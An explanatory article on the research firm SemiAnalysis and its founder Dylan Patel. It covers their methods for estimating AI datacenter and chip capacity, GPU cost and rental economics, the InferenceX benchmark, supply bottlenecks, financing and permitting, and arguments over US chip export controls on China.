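# SemiAnalysis and Dylan Patel: estimates of AI computing capacity and arguments about chip export controls

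## What SemiAnalysis does and how it makes its estimates

SemiAnalysis is a research firm that estimates how much computing hardware the artificial intelligence (AI) industry has, how much more is on the way, and what it costs to own. Dylan Patel founded it in 2020 and still runs it. AI companies disclose little about their chips and buildings, so people who need such figures often work from outside estimates. In a spring 2026 profile, the technology news site The Information described SemiAnalysis as an influential source of these estimates. Patel also argues in public about what the estimates imply, especially for US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China.

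The firm began as a one-person blog. Patel recalled in *How the semiconductor industry actually works*, a 2024 podcast interview, that his early consulting clients were mostly investors and others outside the hardware business who wanted someone to explain it. In late 2021 he put an article about photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that coats a chip before printing, behind a paywall, and had 40 paying subscribers by the next morning. He said in Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x* that he had 90 staff by mid-2026, including many engineers and many former hedge fund employees.

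The newsletter had more than 284,000 monthly readers in August 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Most pay nothing, and full access costs $500 a year. Subscriptions bring in only a fraction of the firm's revenue, according to Longport's *Both Analyst and Investor*. The firm also sells consulting and fourteen "industry models", which are large spreadsheets of data and forecasts that come with regular updates and calls with the analysts. AI Engineer's *SemiAnalysis* lists the firm's customers as AI companies, chipmakers, cloud providers and investors. The AI companies include frontier labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable models. The cloud providers include the hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. A hyperscaler might use the data to see what its rivals are building, and a maker of cooling equipment might use it to see which sites are running late.

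The best available figure for SemiAnalysis's revenue is about $100 million, but it is uncertain. Longport says revenue grew from $20 million to that level. When Sequoia's interviewer raised the same number, Patel replied, "It's as accurate as the information is."

### From chip-making tool to gigawatt

The hardware that SemiAnalysis counts passes through a long chain of companies, starting with those that make the machines for printing circuits. A chip factory, or fab, coats a wafer (a silicon disc that yields many chips) with photoresist, and a printing tool shines light onto it through a mask, which works like a stencil. The fab then adds and removes material and prints again, dozens of times for an advanced chip. The newest tools use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML makes them at commercial scale. Older tools use deep ultraviolet light (DUV).

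TSMC in Taiwan owns most of the leading fabs, which make accelerators, chips built for AI calculations, designed by Nvidia, Google and others. Each accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the HBM. Manufacturers then build the finished packages into servers. A hyperscaler, or one of the smaller specialist clouds called neoclouds, installs the servers in a datacenter and supplies the power and cooling. A lab then uses the machines to train a model or for inference, which means running a trained model for users.

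The common unit for all this is the gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of electric power that the chips and servers draw. Analysts can use it to compare chips, buildings and power stations. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 accelerators, so a gigawatt runs roughly 480,000. But gigawatts don't measure how much computing the chips do. Patel estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips run the openly available DeepSeek model about thirty times as well as the previous generation, Hopper, when engineers have tuned both. A gigawatt of 2026 hardware therefore does far more computing than a gigawatt of 2023 hardware.

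### Counting buildings, chips and tools

Most of the capacity estimates start with individual sites. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* covers more than 6,000 datacenters, and the analysts follow each from bare land to working computers. The first signs of a site are property records and permits, which often appear before any announcement. Satellite images then show grading, foundations and steel. Once the shell is up, the analysts can roughly estimate how much power the building can use from its generators and cooling plant, since servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Utility filings and records that the firm requests under freedom-of-information law show when power arrives. Finally, the analysts compare the site with their separate estimate of where accelerators have gone.

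*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a New Jersey campus that the developer DataOne was building for the cloud company Nebius. DataOne had promised 25 megawatts by July 2025 and 100 by the end of the year. In September it said it would soon deliver a 50-megawatt building, but satellite images showed only enough chillers for 25 megawatts being installed on the roof. Workers were still installing the second batch of chillers in mid-December. SemiAnalysis estimated that the 50 megawatts would be completed in January or February 2026.

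Some of the evidence comes from documents. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that a New Mexico campus would start serving its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues had read the regulatory file on the gas pipeline that the campus needs, found that the state had refused to let it cross state land, and moved their estimate of when the campus would first have power to 2029.

The estimates also leave out many proposed projects. A datacenter can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, so SemiAnalysis gives little weight to a newcomer's announcement of a giant campus for the following year. Requests for large new grid connections in the US add up to more than a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts), and the firm regards the vast majority as speculative. The total therefore depends on judgement about which projects are real, as well as on satellite images.

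For chips, SemiAnalysis uses separate models to estimate tool installations at each fab, wafer output, and accelerator shipments to more than 60 customers. Its analysts multiply shipments by the power each accelerator draws and compare the total with the power data centers can supply. If the chips need more power than that, data centers are the bottleneck; otherwise chips are.

Some of this information is less public than a permit. Patel has gone to around 40 conferences a year, and told Sequoia Capital that he learns there which company supplies which, even when neither has disclosed it. Such evidence can be better for estimating quantities than for explaining why they changed. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from March 2026, Patel said that planned output of Google's TPU accelerators jumped several times within six weeks in the third quarter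 of 2025. He inferred that Anthropic had secured a large purchase before Google's leaders realised how scarce the chips would become, but called this "the narrative I've spun myself" from wafer orders and datacenter contracts.

Patel is fairly modest about how far ahead the method can be used to forecast. A fab takes two to three years to build and a datacenter can take less than one, so land, permits and orders for gas turbines and tools support reasonable estimates for the next few years. For 2035, he said, the error bars are so large that it is hard to make any estimate. The datacenter model nonetheless runs to 2032, and its last years presumably depend more on assumptions about demand than on overhead imagery. Outsiders cannot easily check this because SemiAnalysis sells the full dataset only to institutions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth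 with Satellite Imagery* points to a public counterpart from the research group Epoch AI, which uses similar evidence for US sites.

### What an H100 costs and what it earns

SemiAnalysis also builds financial models. Its *AI Cloud TCO Model* (for "total cost of ownership") estimates what a cloud company spends to own an accelerator and what it can charge in rent. The usual example is Nvidia's H100, the main Hopper chip, which reached customers in 2023. The analysts add up the cost of the chip, server, networking, datacenter, technicians, spare parts and borrowing, then spread the total over an assumed working life. Patel puts the H100's cost at $1.40 an hour over five years.

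A contract at $2.00 an hour leaves 60 cents of profit, or 30% of the price. Patel said roughly 35%, and gave the same figure for a contract at $1.90, where the margin is 26%. He most likely meant markup, since the 50 cents of profit at $1.90 is about 36% of the $1.40 cost. He also reported that some AI labs had recently signed for two to three years at as much as $2.40, which leaves $1.00 of profit, or about 42% of the price.

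All of this assumes that the chip is still worth running in its fifth year. That is disputed in a debate over depreciation, the accounting practice of spreading an asset's cost over its useful life. The investor Michael Burry argues, in Patel's summary, that the useful life is three years or less, because Nvidia triples or quadruples performance about every two years while raising the price by 50% to 100%, and customers should then pay less to rent the older chip. On this view, an H100 that rented for $2.00 in 2024 would rent for $1.00 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027.

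The difference is large enough to decide whether the purchase makes sense. Five years is 43,800 hours, which at $1.40 comes to about $61,300 of cost per chip. If a customer rents the chip for every one of those hours, the owner's result looks like this:

| Rent per hour | Five-year revenue | Margin on revenue |
|---|---:|---:|
| $2.00 throughout | $87,600 | 30% |
| $2.00 for two years, then $2.40 for three | $98,100 | 37% |
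| $2.00 for two years, $1.00 for one, $0.70 for two | $56,100 | −9% |

Unlike an owner who rents by the month, an owner with a five-year fixed-price contract avoids the outcome in the bottom row, provided the customer can pay.

Patel says that an H100 is worth more in 2026 than it was three years earlier. He agrees with the sceptics that the rent on an H100 would fall if Nvidia could make unlimited numbers of its newest chip. But because supply is short, he argues, the rent depends on what a buyer can do with the chip. He points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is much better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run, so the same H100 now produces more text, and customers value that text more. He guesses that the market for GPT-4's output was worth between a few billion and tens of billions of dollars, and that the market for GPT-5.4's is probably worth more than $100 billion.

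Patel's claim is wrong if it is about rent, and makes sense only if it is about the value of what the chip can produce. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* gives an initial rental price of about $4.70 an hour, which climbed above $8 in the first rush, and Hashrate Index estimates that rents then fell by 64–75% from their 2023 peak.

Still, recent prices have supported his view. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and checks their answers against deals, some of which it arranges itself. Its figure for a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By mid-October 2026, an index of transactions in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) was at $2.74, nearly three times the sceptics' $1.00.

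Wear is also a weak objection to the five-year assumption. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that the big cloud companies have retired older Nvidia chips after seven to nine years, and not because the chips had stopped working. But he also argues that a chip earns most of its money early, which equal yearly depreciation charges conceal. Hashrate Index warns that a forecast of permanently firm rents is as fragile as the old forecast of steady decline. The five-year assumption looks safe while accelerators are scarce, but much less safe if supply catches up.

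### InferenceX

A chip's hourly cost means little unless we know how much work the chip does in that hour. SemiAnalysis measures this with InferenceX, a free public test it launched in October 2025 as InferenceMAX. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) explain in *InferenceMAX* that one-off tests quickly become outdated because the software that runs AI models changes every few days, and performance changes with it.

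InferenceX measures the trade-off between a chip's efficiency and its speed for each user. A chip works most efficiently when it handles many users' requests together, but each user then waits longer. Chen and colleagues compare a city bus with a Ferrari, which may cost about the same to own, though the bus spreads the cost over dozens of passengers. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example Patel made up for Sequoia Capital, a machine can serve 100 users at 10 tokens a second each, 1,000 in all, or a single user at 250. If that machine were one H100 at $1.40 an hour, a million tokens would cost about 39 cents in the first case and $1.56 in the second.

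The engineers measure real performance with one program that loads a model onto the chips and another that sends it requests from a set number of simultaneous users, such as 4, 8, 16 or 32. The original tests use random text in three combinations of length: a short question and short answer for chat, a short question and long answer for reasoning, and a long document and short answer for summaries. The engineers also vary how many chips share the model and how precisely the chips store its numbers. They keep each result that no other setting beats on both speed per user and total output, and join these results into a curve. They use the curve and the cost model to calculate the cost per million tokens, and power readings to calculate the energy per token.

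A newer part, AgentX, imitates AI agents that write software. It replays the structure of recorded coding sessions, including the pauses and the subtasks an agent gives to copies of itself, but replaces the users' text with synthetic text. A valid run lasts at least 15 minutes.

SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains how anyone can check a result. The instructions for every test are in a public repository, the logs are open while the test runs, and each point on a chart links to the run that produced it. The firm at first repeated every test nightly, but there came to be too many combinations, so it now reruns a test when the software or another part of the setup changes. In August 2026 the operation used more than 1,000 chips and about 2 megawatts, according to AI Engineer.

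The chipmakers help test their own products by lending hardware and suggesting settings. This helps each chip perform at its best, but someone has to keep the tests fair. Before the launch, AMD noticed that Nvidia's entry for one model included a warm-up period, which AMD had not known was allowed. Chen and colleagues attributed the misunderstanding to their own unclear rules. All sides agreed to drop the warm-up and run that test for up to five times as long.

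InferenceX is the most open part of the firm's work, but it covers less than the paid models do. It runs only AI models that anyone can download, so costs at OpenAI or Anthropic must be inferred from similar models. Chen and colleagues chose DeepSeek's as the closest match to OpenAI's. InferenceX now covers chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, but none by Huawei, so the firm has no equivalent public measurement of China's main domestic accelerator.

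## How much AI computing capacity can be built, and what limits it

SemiAnalysis expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts of AI computing capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. Dylan Patel gave these figures to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (no relation) in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* in August 2026, and called 80 gigawatts the upper bound for 2028. The figures leave out cooling and electrical losses, which add another 20–30%. About 70% of the new capacity is in the US and less than 10% in China.

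The firm kept its 2027 forecast in October and published some of the evidence for it. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts due that year at 40 campuses, most of them more than half built. Customers had also signed slightly under $1 trillion of binding datacenter leases since January. The article responds to the investor Brad Gerstner, who had called a SemiAnalysis forecast of 43 gigawatts too aggressive and guessed about 25. The 40 campuses alone would nearly reach his number, so he can be right only if many of them are delayed or very little else opens. Still, 50 gigawatts is about as much as the world had built by the end of 2024, and a good part of it depends on a few builders. SpaceX alone aims to add 6 to 8 gigawatts in 2027, according to *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026).

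The forecast for 2028 seems to have risen since August. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts US additions alone at 62.2 gigawatts. If the US share is still 70%, the world would add about 89 gigawatts, well above the August figure.

SemiAnalysis' forecast is high by outside standards. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) puts total US capacity at 118 gigawatts in 2030. SemiAnalysis expects the US to add roughly 20 gigawatts in 2026, 35 in 2027 and 62 in 2028, which comes to 117 without counting capacity built earlier. The two firms may define capacity differently, but BloombergNEF has moved closer to SemiAnalysis. Its July forecast was 52% higher than the one it made in December 2025.

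### Why spending runs ahead of capacity

The four largest hyperscalers planned about $600 billion of capital expenditure (capex) for 2026. Dwarkesh Patel calculated in March that this would rent almost 50 gigawatts of computing capacity for a year, and asked why the US was adding only 20. The figures differ partly because hyperscalers mostly buy their hardware instead of renting it. At about $50 billion per gigawatt, $600 billion buys 12 gigawatts, and other companies build the rest of the 20.

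Some of each year's spending pays for capacity that will open in later years, and that share rises when the industry grows faster. Patel said that a big part of Google's $180 billion was going to deposits on gas turbines due in 2028 and 2029, and another part to datacenters for 2027. Companies had likewise paid for some of the 2026 capacity in 2025. Patel estimates that the servers and networks for 100 gigawatts would cost $5 trillion, but that total capex in the year companies bought them would be $7–10 trillion, because companies would also be paying for the next year's buildings and for power plants needed after that.

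### How the bottleneck moves

Patel says the main obstacle to growth keeps changing. A few years ago it was advanced packaging, the step that joins an accelerator to its HBM. SemiAnalysis wrote at the time that neither packaging capacity nor HBM supply was growing fast enough to support the more extreme forecasts of power demand. By 2025 the obstacle was power and datacenters, and in March 2026 Patel said it was chips.

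Patel explains the order by how long each kind of supply takes to expand. Packaging is much simpler than making chips, and datacenters go up much faster than fabs. Amazon has built some datacenters in as little as eight months. For a while, chipmakers could also move capacity from phones and PCs to AI. He thinks this source is nearly exhausted, since Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. His argument is more convincing for processors than for memory, because consumer devices still took more than half of memory output in March.

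Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs, and their new fabs will not add much capacity until late 2027 or 2028. Until then, the industry is short of clean rooms for its tools. Patel expects EUV tools to become the limit by 2028 or 2029, once the clean rooms are built.

The firm's later statements are consistent with this order but make the dates less clear. In October, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that memory and processors could become the main constraint in 2027–28, which suggests that datacenters were still one. At a conference that month, Patel said that memory and substrates, the small boards that chips sit on, were in shortest supply. In Wallstreetcn's transcript of the discussion, Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, agrees that clean rooms are scarce and expects most new ones to open in 2028 and 2029. The shortage could turn into a glut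 if demand slows just as they open, a risk that Howell (2026) also raises in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*.

### How many gigawatts the EUV tools allow

Patel's March calculation starts from one gigawatt of Rubin chips, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. Building that much capacity takes about 55,000 wafers on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, 6,000 on its older 5-nanometre process, and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV tool about 20 times. Patel puts the total at roughly 2 million passes, which implies that the 5-nanometre and memory wafers average about five passes each.

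| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Passes for 3-nanometre wafers | 55,000 × 20 | 1.1 million |
| Passes for all other wafers | 176,000 × about 5 | 0.9 million |
| Passes per tool per year | 75 an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% uptime | 591,000 |
| Tools per gigawatt per year | 2 million ÷ 591,000 | 3.4 (Patel says 3.5) |
| Tools in place by 2030 | 250–300 today + about 430 new | about 700 |
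| Most gigawatts per year | 700 ÷ 3.5 | 200 |

The 430 new tools assume that ASML's output rises steadily from 70 in 2026 to 100 in 2030.

The 200 gigawatts is an upper limit, because phones, PCs and ordinary processors need EUV too, and a tool that arrives during 2030 cannot run for the whole year. On the other hand, Patel left out ASML's continuing improvements in tool speed, which would raise the limit. The limit also depends on chip design. AI chips draw roughly one watt per square millimetre, and Patel says designers could push this to two for perhaps 20% more performance. The same wafers would then account for twice as many gigawatts but only slightly more computing.

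The calculation supports a ceiling for 2030 better than the claim that EUV will be the main limit by 2028. By the end of 2028 there should be around 500 EUV tools, enough for more than 140 gigawatts a year. That is twice Patel's August forecast for 2028, and well above even the higher figure that the firm's US estimate implies. EUV tools would limit AI capacity by 2028 only if other products used a large share of them, and Patel does not say how large a share he expects.

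### Could older fabs fill the gap?

Chipmakers can produce 7-nanometre chips without EUV by exposing each layer several times with DUV tools. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip from 2020, does about 312 trillion calculations a second, and the much newer B100 does only about three times as many at the same numerical precision. Dwarkesh Patel therefore suggested that old fabs might supply another 50 or 100 gigawatts.

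Patel replied that this could happen if compute became valuable enough, but that raw calculation speed understates what newer chips can do. Companies split a large model across many chips (DeepSeek used 160), which must constantly exchange data. Data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in a rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. Smaller transistors let each chip do more of the work, so less data has to cross the slower links. Patel says Blackwell outperforms Hopper by about 20 times on DeepSeek's and Kimi's models at 100 tokens a second per user, though its calculation speed is only two or three times as high.

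This example partly weakens Patel's argument. As he pointed out, Hopper and Blackwell come from the same generation of manufacturing, so the twentyfold gain came from better design and networking. A new 7-nanometre chip could have some but not all of those improvements, as Patel accepts, but he doesn't estimate how large the remaining disadvantage would be. Older fabs would probably add chips that perform worse and use more power, and these would still need memory, which also takes EUV capacity.

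### Would high profits make ASML and Zeiss expand faster?

The economic objection to the EUV limit is harder to answer. The 3.5 EUV tools needed for a gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt itself costs about $50 billion. Dwarkesh Patel estimated that $6 billion of fab investment can produce a gigawatt of chips every year, and that each gigawatt then earns $100 billion a year. Over five years, the first gigawatt earns for five years, the second for four, and so on, for a total of 15 gigawatt-years and $1.5 trillion. Even if half goes to other costs, the return is more than a hundredfold. The earlier Dwarkesh Podcast essay *Thoughts on the AI buildout* also notes that Nvidia could afford to subsidise whole new generations of fabs.

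The $100 billion per gigawatt is too high for 2026. Patel put Anthropic's best figure at about $50 billion, which would lower the return to about sixtyfold. That would still be a very strong incentive to make more tools.

Patel agrees that suppliers will respond, but thinks they will do so slowly. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's tools, about 18 per tool, and he guesses that fewer than a thousand specialists there make them. More than 10,000 other suppliers contribute to each tool. Many have been through booms that ended badly, so each company plans for somewhat less growth than its customers ask for. When Patel spoke in March, Zeiss did not expect to need mirrors for 100 tools a year. By August it did, though he thinks even 100 is too few.

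Patel also said that $10 billion for Zeiss would change things, but that someone would have to do the same for every company in the chain, and that nobody will in the next few years because the world is short of capital. The point about the whole chain is reasonable. The point about capital is weak, since $10 billion is half a percent of the $2 trillion of capex he expects in 2027. His estimate of 100 tools in 2030 therefore depends on how cautious companies will be as well as on what they can physically make. The limit looks fairly hard to raise until about 2028 and much easier to raise by 2030.

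### Could on-site generation solve power?

Only three companies make the most efficient gas turbines, and together they can produce about 60 gigawatts a year for all customers. Patel argues that datacenters can use worse generators instead. SemiAnalysis tracks 16 makers of gas-powered equipment, including converted aircraft engines, ship engines and fuel cells. This equipment can cost more than twice as much per kilowatt, but electricity is a small part of the total cost of computing. Doubling the price of power would raise the cost of an H100 only from $1.40 to about $1.50 an hour. Patel expects about half of new capacity to have its own power supply by the end of the decade.

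Patel also thinks the existing grid has spare capacity, because utilities size it for demand on a few very hot days. Adding enough batteries and backup plants to cover those peaks could free around 200 gigawatts in the US, though he admits the regulation would be difficult.

Labour is a more serious problem. A 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, employed about 5,000 people. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 workers, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel calls this a "humongous constraint" and expects factories in Asia to ship larger pre-assembled sections, which is plausible but has not yet worked at anything close to this scale. His case on power is strong on equipment and cost, but he was too optimistic about the air permits that on-site generators still need. In March he recommended Texas as a place to avoid red tape, and six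 months later the state froze its permits.

### Will two labs control most of the compute?

Patel predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. He includes capacity they rent and capacity Amazon uses to sell Anthropic's models.

Patel's figures for 2026 are not quite consistent. OpenAI began the year with 2 gigawatts and Anthropic with less, and he expects each to end it "above 5". He also says the two labs are taking about 30% of the year's 30 gigawatts of new compute, or about 9 gigawatts. But growing from under 4 gigawatts combined to just over 10 would add only a little more than 6, or about 20% of the new compute. To take 30%, they would have to end the year with nearly 13 gigawatts combined.

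Patel expects the labs to take 40–50% of new capacity in 2027. If they took 45% that year and half of the 70 gigawatts added in 2028, they would have about 70 gigawatts, roughly a third of the 200 or so worldwide. Patel argues that gigawatts understate the labs' position, because new chips do three to five times as much computing per watt as the previous generation and the labs' capacity is mostly new. But other buyers get new chips too, so if the labs take half or less of what is added each year, they cannot end up with most of the computing power unless their chips are better than everyone else's. For the prediction to hold, they would have to take clearly more than half of the additions in 2028, probably 55–65%.

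How much of the new computing capacity AI labs can get depends on price. Compute usually rents for $10–15 million per megawatt a year. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt, so it can outbid most customers. But Patel points out that almost anyone can now cover the usual rent by running an open model such as Kimi, and he thinks the labs would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt to get 70% of new capacity.

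AI labs already pay that much for some of their compute. SpaceX has sold compute to Anthropic and Google for $25–40 million per megawatt. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026) reports prices of about $40 million per megawatt on CoreWeave contracts of three to six months, but only $9.7–18.7 million on five-year contracts. Patel expects most compute to keep selling for less than $20 million per megawatt through 2027, because builders need long contracts to get loans. This helps labs that sign early. Anthropic secured $517 billion of compute deals in 11 months, according to a headline in The Information's *Desperation to Get Data Centers Online Is Reshaping Companies' Bargaining Power*. At $13 million per megawatt, that would pay for about 8 gigawatts for five years.

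The labs' advantage also depends on selling their best models. In August, OpenAI was holding back a model called Astra and had paused some training for two weeks. Patel argued that such limits let cheaper rivals catch up, reducing what the labs earn from each megawatt and their ability to outbid others. OpenAI has since released models under the Astra name, so the limits have been temporary so far.

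### Who pays for it

SemiAnalysis projects about $11 trillion of capital spending from 2024 to 2029, of which companies would pay $6 trillion from their own cash and borrow at least $5 trillion. This seems inconsistent with the firm's own capacity forecast. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the roughly 245 gigawatts that Patel expects from 2026 to 2029 would cost about $12 trillion, excluding power plants and all spending in 2024 and 2025. Cheaper chips from Google and Amazon may close part of the gap. But in October, Wallstreetcn put the cost of a gigawatt at more than $60 billion, up from $40 billion in 2024.

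Patel expects this much borrowing to raise interest rates for everyone. In August he guessed that Meta, which was paying 5–6%, would be willing to pay 8%. By late October the yield on ten-year US government bonds had passed 5%, and CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded nearly 15%. One developer building for Anthropic sold bonds paying 12% interest at 95% of face value. Patel said smaller cloud companies, which account for almost half of demand, now struggle to borrow at all without a long contract from a hyperscaler or a major lab.

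The largest companies have more room to spend, but they have already used much of it. Six hyperscalers have nearly $1.5 trillion of purchase commitments and about as much again in leases, according to a Financial Times count cited in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Patel doubts that hyperscalers can raise capex beyond $2–2.5 trillion in 2027. Suppliers have begun to help finance projects. Nvidia offered to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a single OpenAI campus in Ohio, according to Kuo's *Data Centers Are Becoming A Big Problem For Big Tech* (2026). This keeps projects moving, but if demand disappoints, Nvidia would lose money on its guarantees as well as sales.

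### Who allows it

Local opposition had little effect at first. In September 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that only 1.5 of the roughly 20 gigawatts of capacity under local restrictions faced any delay, because most projects already had their permits or would not need them until the restrictions ended.

State restrictions reach further. Texas Governor Greg Abbott had promoted datacenters, but in June he told regulators to charge them the full cost of their electrical infrastructure, and in August he ordered an audit of those waiting for a grid connection, according to Axios' *Data centers "dug their own grave," says Texas Gov. Greg Abbott* (2026). President Trump called the reversal an economic "mistake", as Lichtenberg reported in *Greg Abbott turned from data center ‘epicenter’ booster to skeptic* (2026). But in an August poll cited by The Jerusalem Post, only 30% of Texans said they would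 support a datacenter in their community. On September 21 Texas also froze environmental permits, which stopped new on-site power plants as well. Oregon has frozen air and water permits until July 2027.

The November elections made a quick reversal less likely. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that voters passed about two dozen of 41 local measures on datacenters and elected a Democratic governor in Texas. *US voters' backlash against data centers tests AI growth and Musk's empire* (Lee, 2026) reports that Democrats also won both chambers of Congress. The incoming Texas governor, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned on a moratorium lasting until the legislature passes new rules.

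Most of the 2027 forecast should hold despite the Texas permitting freeze. Barkin and colleagues found that builders had already started on about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due that year in the top 20 states. Builders had not started on most of the capacity due in 2028, close to 30% of which is in Texas. The Texas grid operator aims to file its audit on December 10, but the filing will not reopen permitting by itself. The freeze will last about eight months if approvals wait for the legislative session to end in May, or nearly a year if they wait for new laws to take effect. Up to 19 gigawatts could then be delayed past 2028, almost as much as the whole US was due to add in 2026.

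## China's computing capacity and the argument over export controls

The US began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to China in October 2022 and has rewritten the rules several times since. Dylan Patel called the first version a failure, but by 2025 his firm, SemiAnalysis, was writing that the controls worked.

| Date | US action | Patel's or SemiAnalysis' view |
|---|---|---|
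| October 2022 | First limits on AI chips and advanced chip-making tools | "US Sanctions Have Failed" (September 2023) |
| October 2023 | Stricter chip limits, covering versions Nvidia had designed for China | Chips controlled fairly well, tools poorly (2024) |
| December 2024 | Limits on HBM | Controls work, mainly because China lacks HBM (September 2025) |
| January 2025 | "Diffusion rule" limiting chip sales to most countries; dropped in May 2025 | Rules of this kind "make the most sense" (November 2026) |
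| November 2026 | Licences for foreign datacenters that serve Chinese companies | Chinese labs should keep renting abroad (a week before the rule) |

Congress may tighten the rules again before the end of the year. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The government currently allows sales of the older H200 case by case. Lawmakers also want the defence bill to include the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to adopt US limits on chip-making tools, according to the Taiwanese report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026).

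### Did Patel change his mind?

Patel was mostly judging different rules. In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) criticised the 2022 rule for covering a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia therefore cut that speed to 400 on two of its chips and kept selling them to China with their computing power intact. The paper also criticised the controls on tools, because SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, bought tools that it said were for older 28-nanometre chips and used them for 7-nanometre ones.

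The October 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test, which addressed the first complaint. In his 2024 podcast interview, Patel therefore thought the US was controlling chips fairly well and tools poorly. His opinion of the tool controls has hardly changed. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) called them "flimsy", the same word as in 2023.

Patel changed his mind about Chinese manufacturing. In 2023 the firm thought SMIC's yields (the share of chips that work) were good, and calculated that 30,000 wafers a month could supply more than 10 million chips the size of an H100 each year. Two years later it described yields on large chips as poor. It expected SMIC to reach 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, but Huawei to ship only 805,000 accelerators that year. Part of the gap is due to phone chips, which take up much of SMIC's capacity, but memory,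 which the 2023 calculation left out, turned out to matter more.

He also seems to have come to view the diffusion rule more favorably. The headline of the firm's 2025 article about it, listed in SemiAnalysis' *Sitemap*, includes "Microsoft Regulatory Capture". By November 2026, he and three colleagues were recommending similar rules in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*.

Patel's case for controls now depends on four claims: AI labs need compute that the US can withhold; the controls have reduced China's supply of it; limits on tools and memory keep China from making its own; and AI is advancing fast enough for a lead of a few years to matter.

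### How much compute does a lab need?

AI labs need talented people and compute. Chinese labs already have the people, and they have done well despite having little compute. Patel said in August 2026 that the leading ones have 100 to 200 megawatts each, apart from ByteDance, which has much more. Anthropic will end the year with over 5 gigawatts, at least 25 times as much. Yet he thought Chinese models were not far behind, and that for now the difference "doesn't matter that much".

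One reason is that training the final model uses a small part of a lab's compute. Anthropic used less than 200 megawatts for about two months to pre-train Mythos, one of its most capable models. Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Patel estimates that labs use about 50% of their compute for research experiments, 40% for serving users and 10% for developing the final model.

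A Chinese lab with 200 megawatts could therefore pre-train a model like Mythos. If it divided its compute in the same way, it would have 20 megawatts for the final run, which would take 20 months on equally good chips. If it used half its compute, the run would take four months, but the lab would have to give up many experiments or users. Releasing models openly helps because other companies can then serve them. In 2025, SemiAnalysis gave this as one reason Chinese labs release their models openly.

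So far, the compute shortage has limited how many experiments Chinese labs can run and how many people they can serve more than it has limited their best models. Patel expects this to change as AI systems take over more research and keep learning after release, because labs would then put more of their compute into training. If he is wrong, withholding compute will achieve much less than its supporters hope.

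### Did controls cause China's share to fall?

Patel estimates that China had 30–35% of the world's new AI capacity in 2022, when the US had 45–50%. China's share is now below 10%. He attributes some of the fall to American investors being more willing than Chinese investors to bet on AI startups.

Chinese technology companies spend far less than US hyperscalers. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the combined capex of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu at $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The four largest US hyperscalers planned about $150 billion a quarter. But the Chinese figure leaves out ByteDance, the biggest Chinese spender, and companies spend less when they cannot buy the chips they want.

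China's datacenters are better evidence that a shortage of chips is limiting its AI compute. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24 gigawatts of datacenters of all kinds in China and 56 in the US. China has about 22% of the world's datacenter capacity, more than twice its share of new AI compute. Many of its datacenters have empty space, though this is partly because developers built too many small ones for an earlier market.

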